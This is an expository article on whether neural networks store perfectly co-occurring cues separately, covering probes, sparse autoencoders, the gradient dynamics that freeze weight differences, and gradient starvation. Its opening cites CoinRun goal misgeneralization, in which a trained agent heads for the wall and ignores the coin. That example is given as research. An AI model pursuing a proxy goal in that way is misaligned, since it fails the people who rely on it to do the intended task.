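# Whether neural networks represent cues separately when the cues always occur together in training

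## What it means for cues to always co-occur, and for a network to store them separately

A cue is any property of the input that could guide a neural network's output, such as a shape, a colour or an object's position. Two cues always co-occur in training when no training example contains one without the other. A network can then give the right answers by using the first cue, the second, or both. It may store a separate record of each cue, a single record of both, or a record of only one, and we cannot tell which from its score on the training examples.

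In CoinRun, a simple platform video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) altered the game so that every training level had its coin at the far right, next to a wall. Heading for the coin and heading for the wall therefore earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Several kinds of internal representation could explain this behaviour. The network might represent the coin separately but not use that information, it might not represent the coin at all, or it might have a single combined representation of the coin and wall that the wall alone can activate.

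### Layers, activations and feature directions

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers (the weights), sums the products, and usually passes the sums through a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training by gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on some examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but a layer's activation, the list of numbers it computes, varies with the input. The notation h(x) denotes a layer's activation on input x. Whether a layer stores coin and wall separately depends on how h(x) changes when the coin or the wall is added to or removed from the picture.

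A list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions, and much research on the inside of networks rests on the idea that networks encode properties as directions in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if the activation is a sum of the form

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where f₁ is the strength of the first feature in the input and w₁ is its feature direction. The features may be complicated functions of the pixels. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, is a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with good evidence behind it, and they allow that non-linear encodings are possible.

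A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. A layer can still represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. This interference is often tolerable if each feature is absent from most inputs.

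Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a layer holds. A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to read a named property from activations. An internal edit changes the activations while the network runs, by removing a direction, adding one, or swapping in part of the activation from another input, to see whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the general form given in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), an encoder turns the activation h into a list of units called latents, f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), where σ is a ReLU or a similar function. A decoder turns the latents back into an approximate activation, ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec, and each latent has its own direction, one column of W_dec. Training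 minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus, in many versions, a penalty that keeps most latents at zero, so the objective doesn't require anyone to name a property such as a coin or a wall in advance.

### Four patterns in the data

Let a and b be the strengths of two cues in an input, where zero means the cue is absent. Perfect co-occurrence means that a is above zero exactly when b is. It has two forms, which differ in how the strengths vary. People often use the same term for two looser patterns. A separating input contains one cue without the other.

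| Pattern | Rule | Example | Separating inputs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-value co-occurrence | b is always the same multiple of a | Two lamps on one dimmer switch | None |
| Shared-support co-occurrence | Both present or both absent, with independent strengths | Fur and ears in idealised animal pictures | None |
| Nesting | b is present only if a is, but a can appear alone | Dog (a) and golden retriever (b) | One kind only |
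| Strong but imperfect correlation | Usually together, sometimes not | "December" and "Christmas" in passages of text | Both kinds, but few |

If two cues have identical values once they are on the same scale, a − b is zero on every input, so the data do not vary along the direction in which one cue rises while the other falls. The data do vary along that direction if the cues only share support, meaning that they are nonzero on the same inputs but can take different values. Elhage and colleagues build such data by letting one random draw decide whether a whole group of features is zero. If it is not, each feature takes its own value between 0 and 1. The ordinary correlation coefficient does not reliably identify this pattern. If the group is present in a share p of inputs, the coefficient for two of its features is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p). This is 0.74 when p is 0.05 and zero when p is 1, even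 though the two features always appear together in both cases.

Nested cues can have only a modest correlation. *Feature Hedging* (2025), a study of SAEs, gives an example in which the first feature is present in a quarter of inputs and the second in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The correlation between their presences is only about 0.4, even though the second feature never occurs without the first. Conversely, a high correlation can leave plenty of exceptions. If two cues are each present in half of all inputs and have a correlation of 0.9, one still appears without the other in 5% of inputs, or 50,000 in a training set of a million examples.

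Researchers use "correlated features" for any of the four. Elhage and colleagues use the phrase for shared support. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use it for words that tend to appear in the same stretch of text, which is imperfect correlation. *Feature Hedging* covers nesting, although its subtitle refers to correlated features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso control correlation and hierarchy separately in their synthetic data. The LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* uses "correlated" only for the features' strengths. Each input combines one of two x features with one of two y features, and all four combinations are equally common. In the "correlated" runs both features in a combination have the same strength, and in the "uncorrelated" runs their strengths are independent. The post also tries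 data in which some inputs contain a single feature, and those are separating inputs. A finding that networks represent correlated features separately may therefore have depended on inputs where one feature appears without the other, which perfect co-occurrence rules out.

### The data that trained the network and the data that trained the tool

Co-occurrence is a property of a dataset, and a study of a trained network usually involves two datasets, one used to train the network and another used to train the probe or SAE applied to it. The cues may always co-occur in either dataset or in both.

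In CoinRun, the cues co-occur in the network's own training data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead made concepts co-occur in the data used to train interpretability tools. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often, for example, positive sentiment coincided with science. They then trained probes and SAEs on the activations these sentences produced in two pretrained language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, whose weights they left unchanged. The models had learned from ordinary text, where writing about science is not always positive, so if a tool fails to separate sentiment from science, the failure may lie entirely in the tool.

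A probe can mislead if it is trained only on images where two cues occur together. Suppose a layer stores coin and wall in separate coordinates, each +1 when the object is present and −1 when it is absent, and the probe's training images always show both objects or neither. A coin probe that reads only the coin coordinate classifies every image correctly, with a margin (the distance between the images and its decision boundary) of 1. A probe that reads both coordinates equally is also always correct, but its margin is √2. Standard training methods favour the wider margin. When shown a wall without a coin, the second probe outputs exactly zero, which is on its decision boundary. If the layer stored only the wall, a coin probe trained on these images would still score 100 per cent on them.

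*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a more general version. The proof favours the probe by assuming that the layer holds the two properties in separate coordinates, and that the coordinates for the probed property are enough for perfect accuracy. A maximum-margin probe still puts weight on the other property's coordinates if they help with the examples nearest the boundary. The two properties need not be perfectly correlated, because a few such examples are enough.

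In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much this matters in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier trained on photographs. They trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, they then collected horse-free images that the probe wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The second probe had no pictures of horses in its training data. Probes trained this way still detected their target objects with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 would mean identical). High accuracy therefore does not rule out that a probe relies mostly on an object's surroundings.

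### Three senses of "separate"

Let A and B be inputs that are identical except that A has only the first cue and B has only the second. The layer's activations for them are h(A) and h(B).

The cues are *distinguishable* in a layer if some function g of its activations gives different outputs for them, so that g(h(A)) ≠ g(h(B)). Since g may be any function, for a single pair of inputs this means only that h(A) ≠ h(B). The cues are *merged* if h(A) = h(B), in which case every later layer that depends only on this one responds identically to the two inputs. With many pairs, such as coins and walls in many different levels, the same function has to distinguish the cues in every pair, and a layer can merge the cues in some levels and not in others. Exact equality is an idealisation, and in practice a difference too small for the later layers to use has much the same effect.

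The cues are *linearly separate* if their feature directions differ. In a layer where h = au + bv plus contributions from everything else, this means u and v do not lie on the same line.

Whether two cues are *causally separate* depends on how the network uses its activations. Changing the activation for one cue must change the output as adding that cue to the input or removing it would, without changing the other cue's effect.

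Cues can be distinguishable without being linearly separate. For example, a layer might consist of a single number, h = a + 2b, where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The four possible inputs give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lookup table recovers both cues without error. But the layer has only one direction, which both cues share. If the four inputs are equally common, the best linear readout explains 80 per cent of the variance in the second cue and only 20 per cent in the first. If the cues can vary in strength, the lookup table fails too, because the first cue alone at strength 2 gives the same number as the second alone at strength 1.

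*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar case, h = a − b, which puts the two cues at opposite ends of one line. No linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either cue, however rare the cues are. A ReLU readout recovers both exactly unless they are present together, when they cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input. If the cues are independent and each is present in 5 per cent of inputs, the ReLU readout still explains about 95 per cent of the variance. If they always occurred together, they would cancel in every input that contained them, and the readout could not detect either.

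With three or more cues, two different combinations can produce the same activation even if no two cues share a direction. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each cue alone gives a distinct activation, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, which is also the activation for the empty input, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

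Linear separation does not guarantee causal separation. Suppose h = (a, b), with one coordinate for each cue, and the output is the sum of the two cues, but the later layers get the second cue from a copy that reaches them by another route. Adding the second cue to the input raises the output by 1, but setting b to zero doesn't change the output because the later layers don't use b.

Real networks contain activations that probes can read but that don't affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten objects in an image. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a separate activation for each. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those activations for ones from an image with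 a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image could shift the answer from 1 to 2. So the three senses do not form a strict hierarchy. Even the one-number code h = a + 2b allows a selective edit, since changing 3 to 2 removes the first cue and keeps the second.

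Overlap between directions causes a different failure. Suppose a network represents the first cue along u = (1, 0) and the second along v = (0.8, 0.6), and later layers measure the second cue by projecting onto v. An input with only the second cue has the activation (0.8, 0.6), which gives a measurement of 1. A common way to erase the first cue is to delete the activation's entire component along u. This leaves (0, 0.6) and lowers the measurement of the second cue to 0.36, even though the first cue was absent. Subtracting only the first cue's actual contribution, which is zero here, would have left the measurement at 1. Whether two cues count as causally separate therefore depends partly on which edits the experimenter allows.

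Mueller and colleagues looked for such side effects in their language models. Most of the latents in their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tracked a single concept, but intervening on the best latent for one concept often shifted other concepts too. Interventions on different latents hardly interacted with each other, so neither tracking a single concept nor having effects that don't interact guaranteed that a latent would affect only one concept.

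If an edit to a network's activations has no effect, this shows that the network doesn't use the edited information only if the same edit has been shown to work somewhere it should. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers used a probe to find a direction towards a different answer, then pushed a language model's activations in that direction at the point where the model gives its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. This test was their planned check that the push worked at all, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

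### Why measurement needs separating inputs

All these definitions concern inputs with one cue alone, and data with perfect co-occurrence contain none. Suppose a layer has h = au + bv and the cues have identical-value co-occurrence, so that a = b throughout the data. Every activation is then a multiple of u + v. If that sum is (2, 2), the directions could be u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2), which puts coin and wall at right angles, or u = v = (1, 1), which merges them. The two layers produce the same activations on every input in the data, so no analysis of those activations can distinguish them. One picture of a coin without a wall would distinguish them, because its activation is (2, 0) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second.

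*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that nobody can test whether a language model's representation of sentiment varies independently of topic without cases where one changes and the other doesn't. The paper compares this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them doesn't reveal the difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, what an experimenter can learn about a representation depends on the available ways of interacting with it.

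The other patterns provide more information, but using it requires an assumption. Under shared support, an experimenter who knows both strengths for each input can regress h on a and b to recover u and v, because the strengths vary independently. The fit covers only inputs where both cues are present. Extending it to inputs with a single cue requires the layer to stay linear as the other cue's strength falls to zero, which fails if a ReLU switches on or off along the way. Under nesting, inputs with the first cue alone give u directly, and subtracting their h from the h of inputs with both cues gives the effect of adding the second. That effect equals v if the cues' effects add. Nobody can check this for dogs and golden retrievers, because no input contains a golden retriever without a dog.

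Theorems about recovering hidden factors from data can exclude perfect co-occurrence by assumption. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that a method can recover the factors behind observations without labels, even when the factors are statistically dependent. Their main conditions are that each factor changes the observation in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, and that every combination of factor values can occur. The second condition can hold when factors are strongly correlated, but not when they always co-occur, because then some combinations, such as a coin without a wall, never appear. Mueller and colleagues similarly conclude that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory. The number of exceptions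 needed in an actual training run has to be found empirically.

Numerical scores for separation have the same problem, so they must be computed on inputs where the cues differ. A popular score, the mean correlation coefficient, finds the unit that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. In the version that Mueller and colleagues describe, two concepts may share a unit. On data that always couple coin and wall, a single unit that responds only to coin-with-wall would correlate perfectly with each, and the score for separation would be a perfect 1.0 even though the unit merges them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that this score does not distinguish correlation among the factors from recovery of them, and recommends a measure of explained variance (R²) for correlated factors. But when the two cues always have identical values, the merged unit predicts both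 exactly, so it gets a perfect score on that measure too.

Experimenters can often separate the cues by moving the coin or painting it out of the frame, but they need a baseline to interpret the results. A network trained without lone coins still computes some activation for one, and part of that activation may not come from training. Even a layer with random, untrained weights gives different activations to almost any two different pictures, so finding that h(A) ≠ h(B) is weak evidence that training made the network store the cues separately. Running the same pictures through an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the difference existed before training.

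## What gradient descent can learn from cues that never come apart

When two cues have identical values in every training input, gradient descent never changes the difference between the first-layer weights applied to them. This provably holds for a network of any depth, with or without ReLUs, as long as each cue is a single number in the input. Real coins and walls are more complicated than single numbers, and that changes the conclusion.

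### Two weight columns with the same gradient

Suppose one coordinate of the input x holds the strength a of cue A, and another holds the strength b of cue B. The first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, which gives

z = Wx = au + bv + (terms from the other coordinates)

where u and v are the columns of W that multiply a and b. Before any ReLU, these columns are the two cues' feature directions.

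For each training example i, backpropagation (the method that traces the output error back through the layers) produces an error vector δᵢ, which gives the change in z that would reduce the error fastest. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, write the first-layer update as this vector times the input. Summed over the examples, with learning rate η, the update is

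ΔW = η Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

so that Δu = η Σᵢ aᵢδᵢ and Δv = η Σᵢ bᵢδᵢ. They derive the rule for a linear network, but different later layers would change only δᵢ, so the same form holds for ReLU networks. If aᵢ = bᵢ in every example, the two sums are equal term by term. Both columns move by the same amount at every step, and u − v keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. Training outputs involve only the sum u + v, so they don't depend on this difference.

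When only cue A is present, at strength 1, z is u plus the other terms, and when only cue B is present at the same strength, z is v plus the same terms. The two values differ by u − v, exactly as they would in an untrained copy of the network. Gradient descent alone therefore neither separates nor merges the cues in this layer.

If b is always k times a, then Δv = kΔu, and the frozen quantity is ku − v.

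### Adam and weight decay

Few large networks are trained with plain gradient descent. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, has become the default in many frameworks. For every weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and its step is the first divided by the square root of the second. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) defines all these operations element-wise, so a weight's step depends only on its own history of gradients. When a = b, matching entries of u and v have the same history and take the same steps, so u − v again stays constant.

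Adam differs from gradient descent when the cues are proportional. If b = 2a, every gradient for v is twice the corresponding gradient for u, but Adam also divides it by a number twice as large, so the two steps are equal apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Adam therefore keeps u − v fixed, whereas gradient descent would keep 2u − v fixed.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the shrinking factor as one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient λ. Since the Adam steps for u and v are identical, they cancel in the difference, which leaves

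(u − v) after the step = (1 − ηλ) × (u − v) before it.

The difference between u and v therefore shrinks exponentially. The sum u + v also shrinks, but errors on the training examples keep restoring it. Once u and v are nearly equal, the first hidden layer has merged the cues.

How much of the starting difference fades depends on the learning rate, the weight decay λ and the number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models, whereas *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as a value practitioners often use. After 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, 0.7 per cent of the difference remains with λ = 0.1 and 61 per cent with λ = 0.01. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which slows the fading.

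The older practice was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss. This is equivalent to weight decay in plain gradient descent but not in Adam, as Loshchilov and Hutter show, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running average as the rest of the gradient. Weights with a history of large gradients then decay less, so a difference between the weights on two useful cues will generally fade more slowly.

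### The arithmetic for a single output

In a model with one output, f = ua + vb, the weights u and v are now single numbers. The target is 1 when both cues are present and 0 when neither is. If each cue has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, any weights with u + v = 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only A, and (0, 1), which uses only B. The gradients for u and v are equal, so weights that start at zero rise together and stop at 0.5 each. The model then outputs 0.5 when only one cue is present.

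If cue B instead has the value 2, its gradient is always twice A's, so the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 2 and stop at 0.2 and 0.4, where 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Cue A alone then yields 0.2, and cue B alone yields 0.8 because both its weight and its value are larger.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, give the general rule behind both results. Every gradient in such a model is a combination of training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs throughout training. Only one perfect fit has this form, and it is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. They also prove that Adam, started at zero, converges to weights of equal size whenever some perfect fit has weights of equal size and the right signs. With cue values of 1 and 2, both weights are 1/3.

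With a random start, these numbers also include the part of the initial values that gradient descent cannot change. If u starts at 0.3 and v at −0.1, their difference is still 0.4 after training.

| Cue values (A, B) | Optimiser | Starting weights | Final weights | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Gradient descent or Adam | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | Gradient descent | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
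| 1, 2 | Adam | 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1 | Gradient descent or Adam | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1, 2 | Gradient descent | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.48, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The fourth model relies more on cue A entirely because of its starting weights, and a different random seed could reverse this. An experimenter who tested only that model might wrongly conclude that it had learned this from the data. If plain gradient descent included weight decay, both of the model's weights would converge to 1/(2 + λ), or about 0.498 when λ is 0.01.

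The value 0.5 is specific to linear models. The function ReLU(a + b − 1) fits the same data perfectly and gives 0 for either cue alone, while 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) also fits perfectly and gives 1. The training examples therefore don't determine whether a network treats one cue as no evidence, half the evidence or enough evidence. But both functions, like any network whose first layer has u = v, depend only on the sum a + b, so they respond equally to A alone and B alone.

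### Why depth does not help

Gradient descent generally learns more slowly along directions in which the inputs vary less, and the frozen difference is the extreme case. If two cues each have variance 1 and correlation r, the inputs have variance 1 + r along the sum of the cues and 1 − r along their difference. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) uses this split to explain why highly correlated features often get large weights of opposite sign. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, show that in a one-layer linear network the weight error along each direction decays as e^(−λt/τ), where λ is here the variance along that direction and τ is a constant set by the learning rate.

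Suppose the target is the value of cue A, and r = 0.99. Starting from zero, the weights first reach about 0.5 and 0.5, as if the cues were identical. They then move to 1 and 0, but 199 times more slowly, which is the ratio of 1.99 to 0.01. If training stops early, the model treats the cues alike even though the data could have separated them. Advani and Saxe find that noise in the targets does the most damage along low-variance directions, such as the difference between these cues, so a few noisy examples where the cues differ can teach a model a large and wrong difference.

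At r = 1 the variance is zero and the second stage never starts. Advani and Saxe call the set of such directions a frozen subspace, where the weights never change from their initial values. Large layers have many such directions, because P training examples can span at most P directions. *Minnorm training* (2018) shows that, in linear networks, also minimising the size of the weights during training removes their components in the frozen subspace, and that the network then matches the test performance of one whose frozen weights have been pruned.

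Adding layers makes the learning dynamics much more complicated, even without ReLUs. Saxe and colleagues analyse a network with two weight matrices, W¹ and W², by splitting the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. Each has a singular value s, which measures how strongly its input pattern predicts its output pattern. If training starts from small weights, the strength m of a mode follows an S-shaped curve,

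m(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀)

where m₀ is the strength at the start. The time a mode needs is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong relations first and approaches a relation of strength zero never.

This solution assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated, which identical cues violate. The equation it comes from has no such restriction:

τ dW¹/dt = W²ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W²W¹Σˣ)

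Σˣ is the average of xxᵀ over the training data, and Σʸˣ is the average of yxᵀ, where y is the target. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) studies correlated inputs with an equation of the same form. The difference direction d has 1 for cue A, −1 for cue B and 0 elsewhere. Every training input has a = b, so xᵀd = 0, and Σˣd and Σʸˣd are both zero. Multiplying the equation for W¹ on the right by d therefore shows that W¹d = u − v never changes.

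If a difference between the cues varies but doesn't help to predict the target, then s = 0 even though the inputs vary along d. The formula for m(t) becomes m₀/(1 + 2m₀t/τ), which falls slowly to zero, so training removes the difference's effect on the output. When the cues are identical, by contrast, training doesn't change the first-layer difference.

The later weights do learn, and they determine how much a frozen difference affects the output. In a linear network with 100 hidden units and random starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, trained to output 1 when both cues are present, the hidden activations for A alone and B alone share a component of length about 0.59 and differ by a vector of length about 0.14. A probe trained on inputs where the cues appear separately could easily tell them apart. But the output weights line up with the shared component, and the difference vector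 is random, so in 100 dimensions it is nearly at right angles to them. The two outputs are both close to 0.5 and typically differ by only about 0.01.

### Which assumptions real cues break

The derivation gives each cue one coordinate, but a coin or a wall covers many pixels. This difference alone changes little. Suppose a coin always covers the same 20 pixels, a wall always covers another 80, and all 100 pixels have brightness 1 on a black background. The weights on these 100 pixels then all receive the same gradient. In the one-layer model, if they start at zero, they all end at 0.01, so the coin alone yields 0.2 and the wall alone 0.8, as in the example with cue values 1 and 2. The derivation's assumption that the cues contribute equally fails here, and the larger cue contributes more.

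Cues that always occur together can still vary in strength independently. For example, a coin may be partly hidden while the wall is in full view. The cues then no longer have identical values, but they still have shared-support co-occurrence. Because the difference between their values now varies, gradient descent can change the difference between their weights, but whether that separates the cues depends on the task. Suppose the strengths a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whenever the cues are present, and the target is still 1 for present and 0 for absent. A one-layer model without a constant term ends with both weights at 6/7, whatever its starting weights. With identical cues, the random initial difference between the weights would have remained. If cue A always has strength 1 when present and only cue B varies, the weights end at 1 for A and 0 for B,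 because A alone predicts the target exactly and any use of B would add error. So a model trained on cues that always occur together can end up using only one of them, even though neither is harder to detect. A task that requires both strengths, such as reconstructing the input, would favor separate directions.

Convolutional networks, which most image classifiers and many game-playing agents use, violate another assumption, that each cue has its own weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The filter's gradient is the sum, over all positions, of the error at each position multiplied by the image patch there, so coin patches and wall patches train the same weights. Even a random filter usually responds differently to a round yellow patch and a straight grey one, and the responses appear at different places in the layer's output. The first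 layer will therefore almost never merge a coin with a wall.

The same argument can apply to a later layer that combines a unit that responds to coins with a unit that responds to walls. The layer's weight update is again an error vector times its inputs, which are now the activations of those units. If the two units had equal activations on every training image throughout training, the weights on them would receive identical gradients. Real units will rarely match exactly. When they nearly match, the two gradients differ by Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)δᵢ, where a and b now stand for the two activations. This difference is small when the mismatches are small or only weakly correlated with the errors.

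Finally, the derivation assumes that both cues are available to the layer from the start. Colour is present in the raw pixels, but a network may need several trained layers before any unit represents shape. If the network can use one cue to reduce the error before it has built a representation of the other, what it learns also depends on the order in which it learns them.

### When the first cue learned removes the error signal for the second

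Every weight update contains the error as a factor. In a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the error for an example of the positive class is one minus the probability the network gives to that class. This error is 0.5 when the network's score for the class is 0, and 0.007 when the score is 5. If an easy cue raises the score to 5 on every example, the weights for a harder cue get about 1/75 of the gradient they got at the start.

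Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They proved a version of it for a two-layer ReLU network trained on data in which one cue appears in every example of a class and a second cue appears in only some of them. Neither cue appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If the second cue appears in a tenth of the examples, and training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident on the whole class, its confidence when shown only the second cue is at most 72 per cent.

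Their bound rules out very little when the cues always co-occur, because the ceiling rises to 99.99 per cent as the second cue's share of examples rises to 1. The equations for the two cues' weights become identical, so both weights grow at the same rate, as in the derivation for identical values. When cues always co-occur, one can starve the other only if they differ in strength, in how much they vary or in how hard they are to compute.

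Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in photographs. A standard deep network trained on these images classified altered test images perfectly, but got only 43.2 per cent of unaltered ones right. The researchers attribute the low score to the brightness cue appearing more often than features such as whiskers, although brightness is also much easier to compute. An unaltered photograph still has some brightness, which can lead the network to choose the wrong animal. The test therefore shows which cue controlled the network's answers, but not whether the network had learned anything about whiskers.

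In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define the effect more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a two-class task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, under cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks. Its "features" are directions along which the network's response to the training data varies, and they need not match anything a person would name. A coin and a wall with identical values would count as a single feature, so the theorem can't be used to predict which of the two the network would rely on.

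In an example they borrow, a network trains on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can reach zero training error either by reading the arrows or by learning chess. Once it can read the arrows, almost no error remains from which it could learn chess.

The choice of optimiser can affect how strongly an easy cue dominates. In Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units separates two groups of points using only their horizontal positions, even when trained with Adam. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a difference between optimisers when they added a small coloured patch to images of handwritten digits, red for 0 and green for 1 and 2, and swapped the colours at test time. A two-layer network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent classified 66.6 per cent of the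 test digits correctly, against 86 per cent for one trained with Adam. This fits the arithmetic above, where the weaker cue got a third of the response under Adam and a fifth under gradient descent, because Adam's steps depend much less on the size of the gradient. That may not fully explain the result, because the digits and the patch also differ in complexity.

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty keeps the easy cue from driving the scores very high, so some error remains for other cues to reduce. They tested it on digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, close to the limit of about 75 per cent that label noise sets for any method. The network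 still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, and the digit's shape could outweigh them. However, colour and label disagreed in many of the training images, and the researchers used the test images to tune the method. The penalty cannot help when cues have identical values. It changes the error vectors δᵢ but not the inputs they multiply, so u and v still receive equal gradients.

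When one cue dominates a network's answers, the other may still be readable inside the network. Vasudeva and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95 per cent of the time. With stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images was 0.8 per cent, which means the digit almost completely controlled the answer. After they retrained only the last layer, on data in which digit and vehicle were no longer linked, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 71 per cent. The earlier layers therefore already held usable information about the vehicles. It is unclear how much of that information came from training, because layers with random weights also preserve some. The digit and vehicle also disagreed in 5 per cent of the training pictures,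 so the network had some examples that separated the two cues.

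## How small models arrange features that occur together

A network has to keep two cues at least partly separate to reconstruct them when their strengths vary independently, but not to report that they are present. Researchers study reconstruction in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after compressing it through a narrow layer. In the smallest autoencoders, each feature's direction is a column of one weight matrix, so researchers can compare two columns to see whether the features share a direction.

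### The toy model

The model that Elhage and colleagues built takes a list x of n feature strengths, compresses it to m numbers, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The decoder uses the same matrix, transposed, so it reads feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ. This arrangement is known as tied weights. The bias b adds one learned constant per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

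L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is a chosen importance for feature i. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the others.

Without the ReLU, the best such model performs principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the m directions along which the inputs vary most. It never represents more than m features usefully. The ReLU turns negative interference into zero, so two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, as in the code h = a − b. When features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), the trained models use superposition.

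The experiments on co-occurrence use sets of features that switch on and off together, but each feature's strength when active is independent of the others'. The researchers also built sets in which only one feature can be active at a time, and training tended to place those features in opposite directions.

### Right angles, side by side, or merged

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two hidden dimensions on two pairs of co-occurring features, and found that the models represented the two members of each pair at right angles. A plane can't hold four directions that are all at right angles to each other, so each feature had to share its line with a feature from the other pair.

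With three pairs in two dimensions, placing the two features in every pair at right angles was no longer the best arrangement. Instead, the features' six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. Neighbouring directions interfere positively, so the presence of one feature raises the output for its partner, which is also present. The researchers note that six independent features would not form this hexagon. In some runs, a pair merged onto a single direction even though a separated arrangement would have had lower loss. The researchers attribute this to gradient descent failing to find the best solution, which is common when the hidden layer has only two dimensions.

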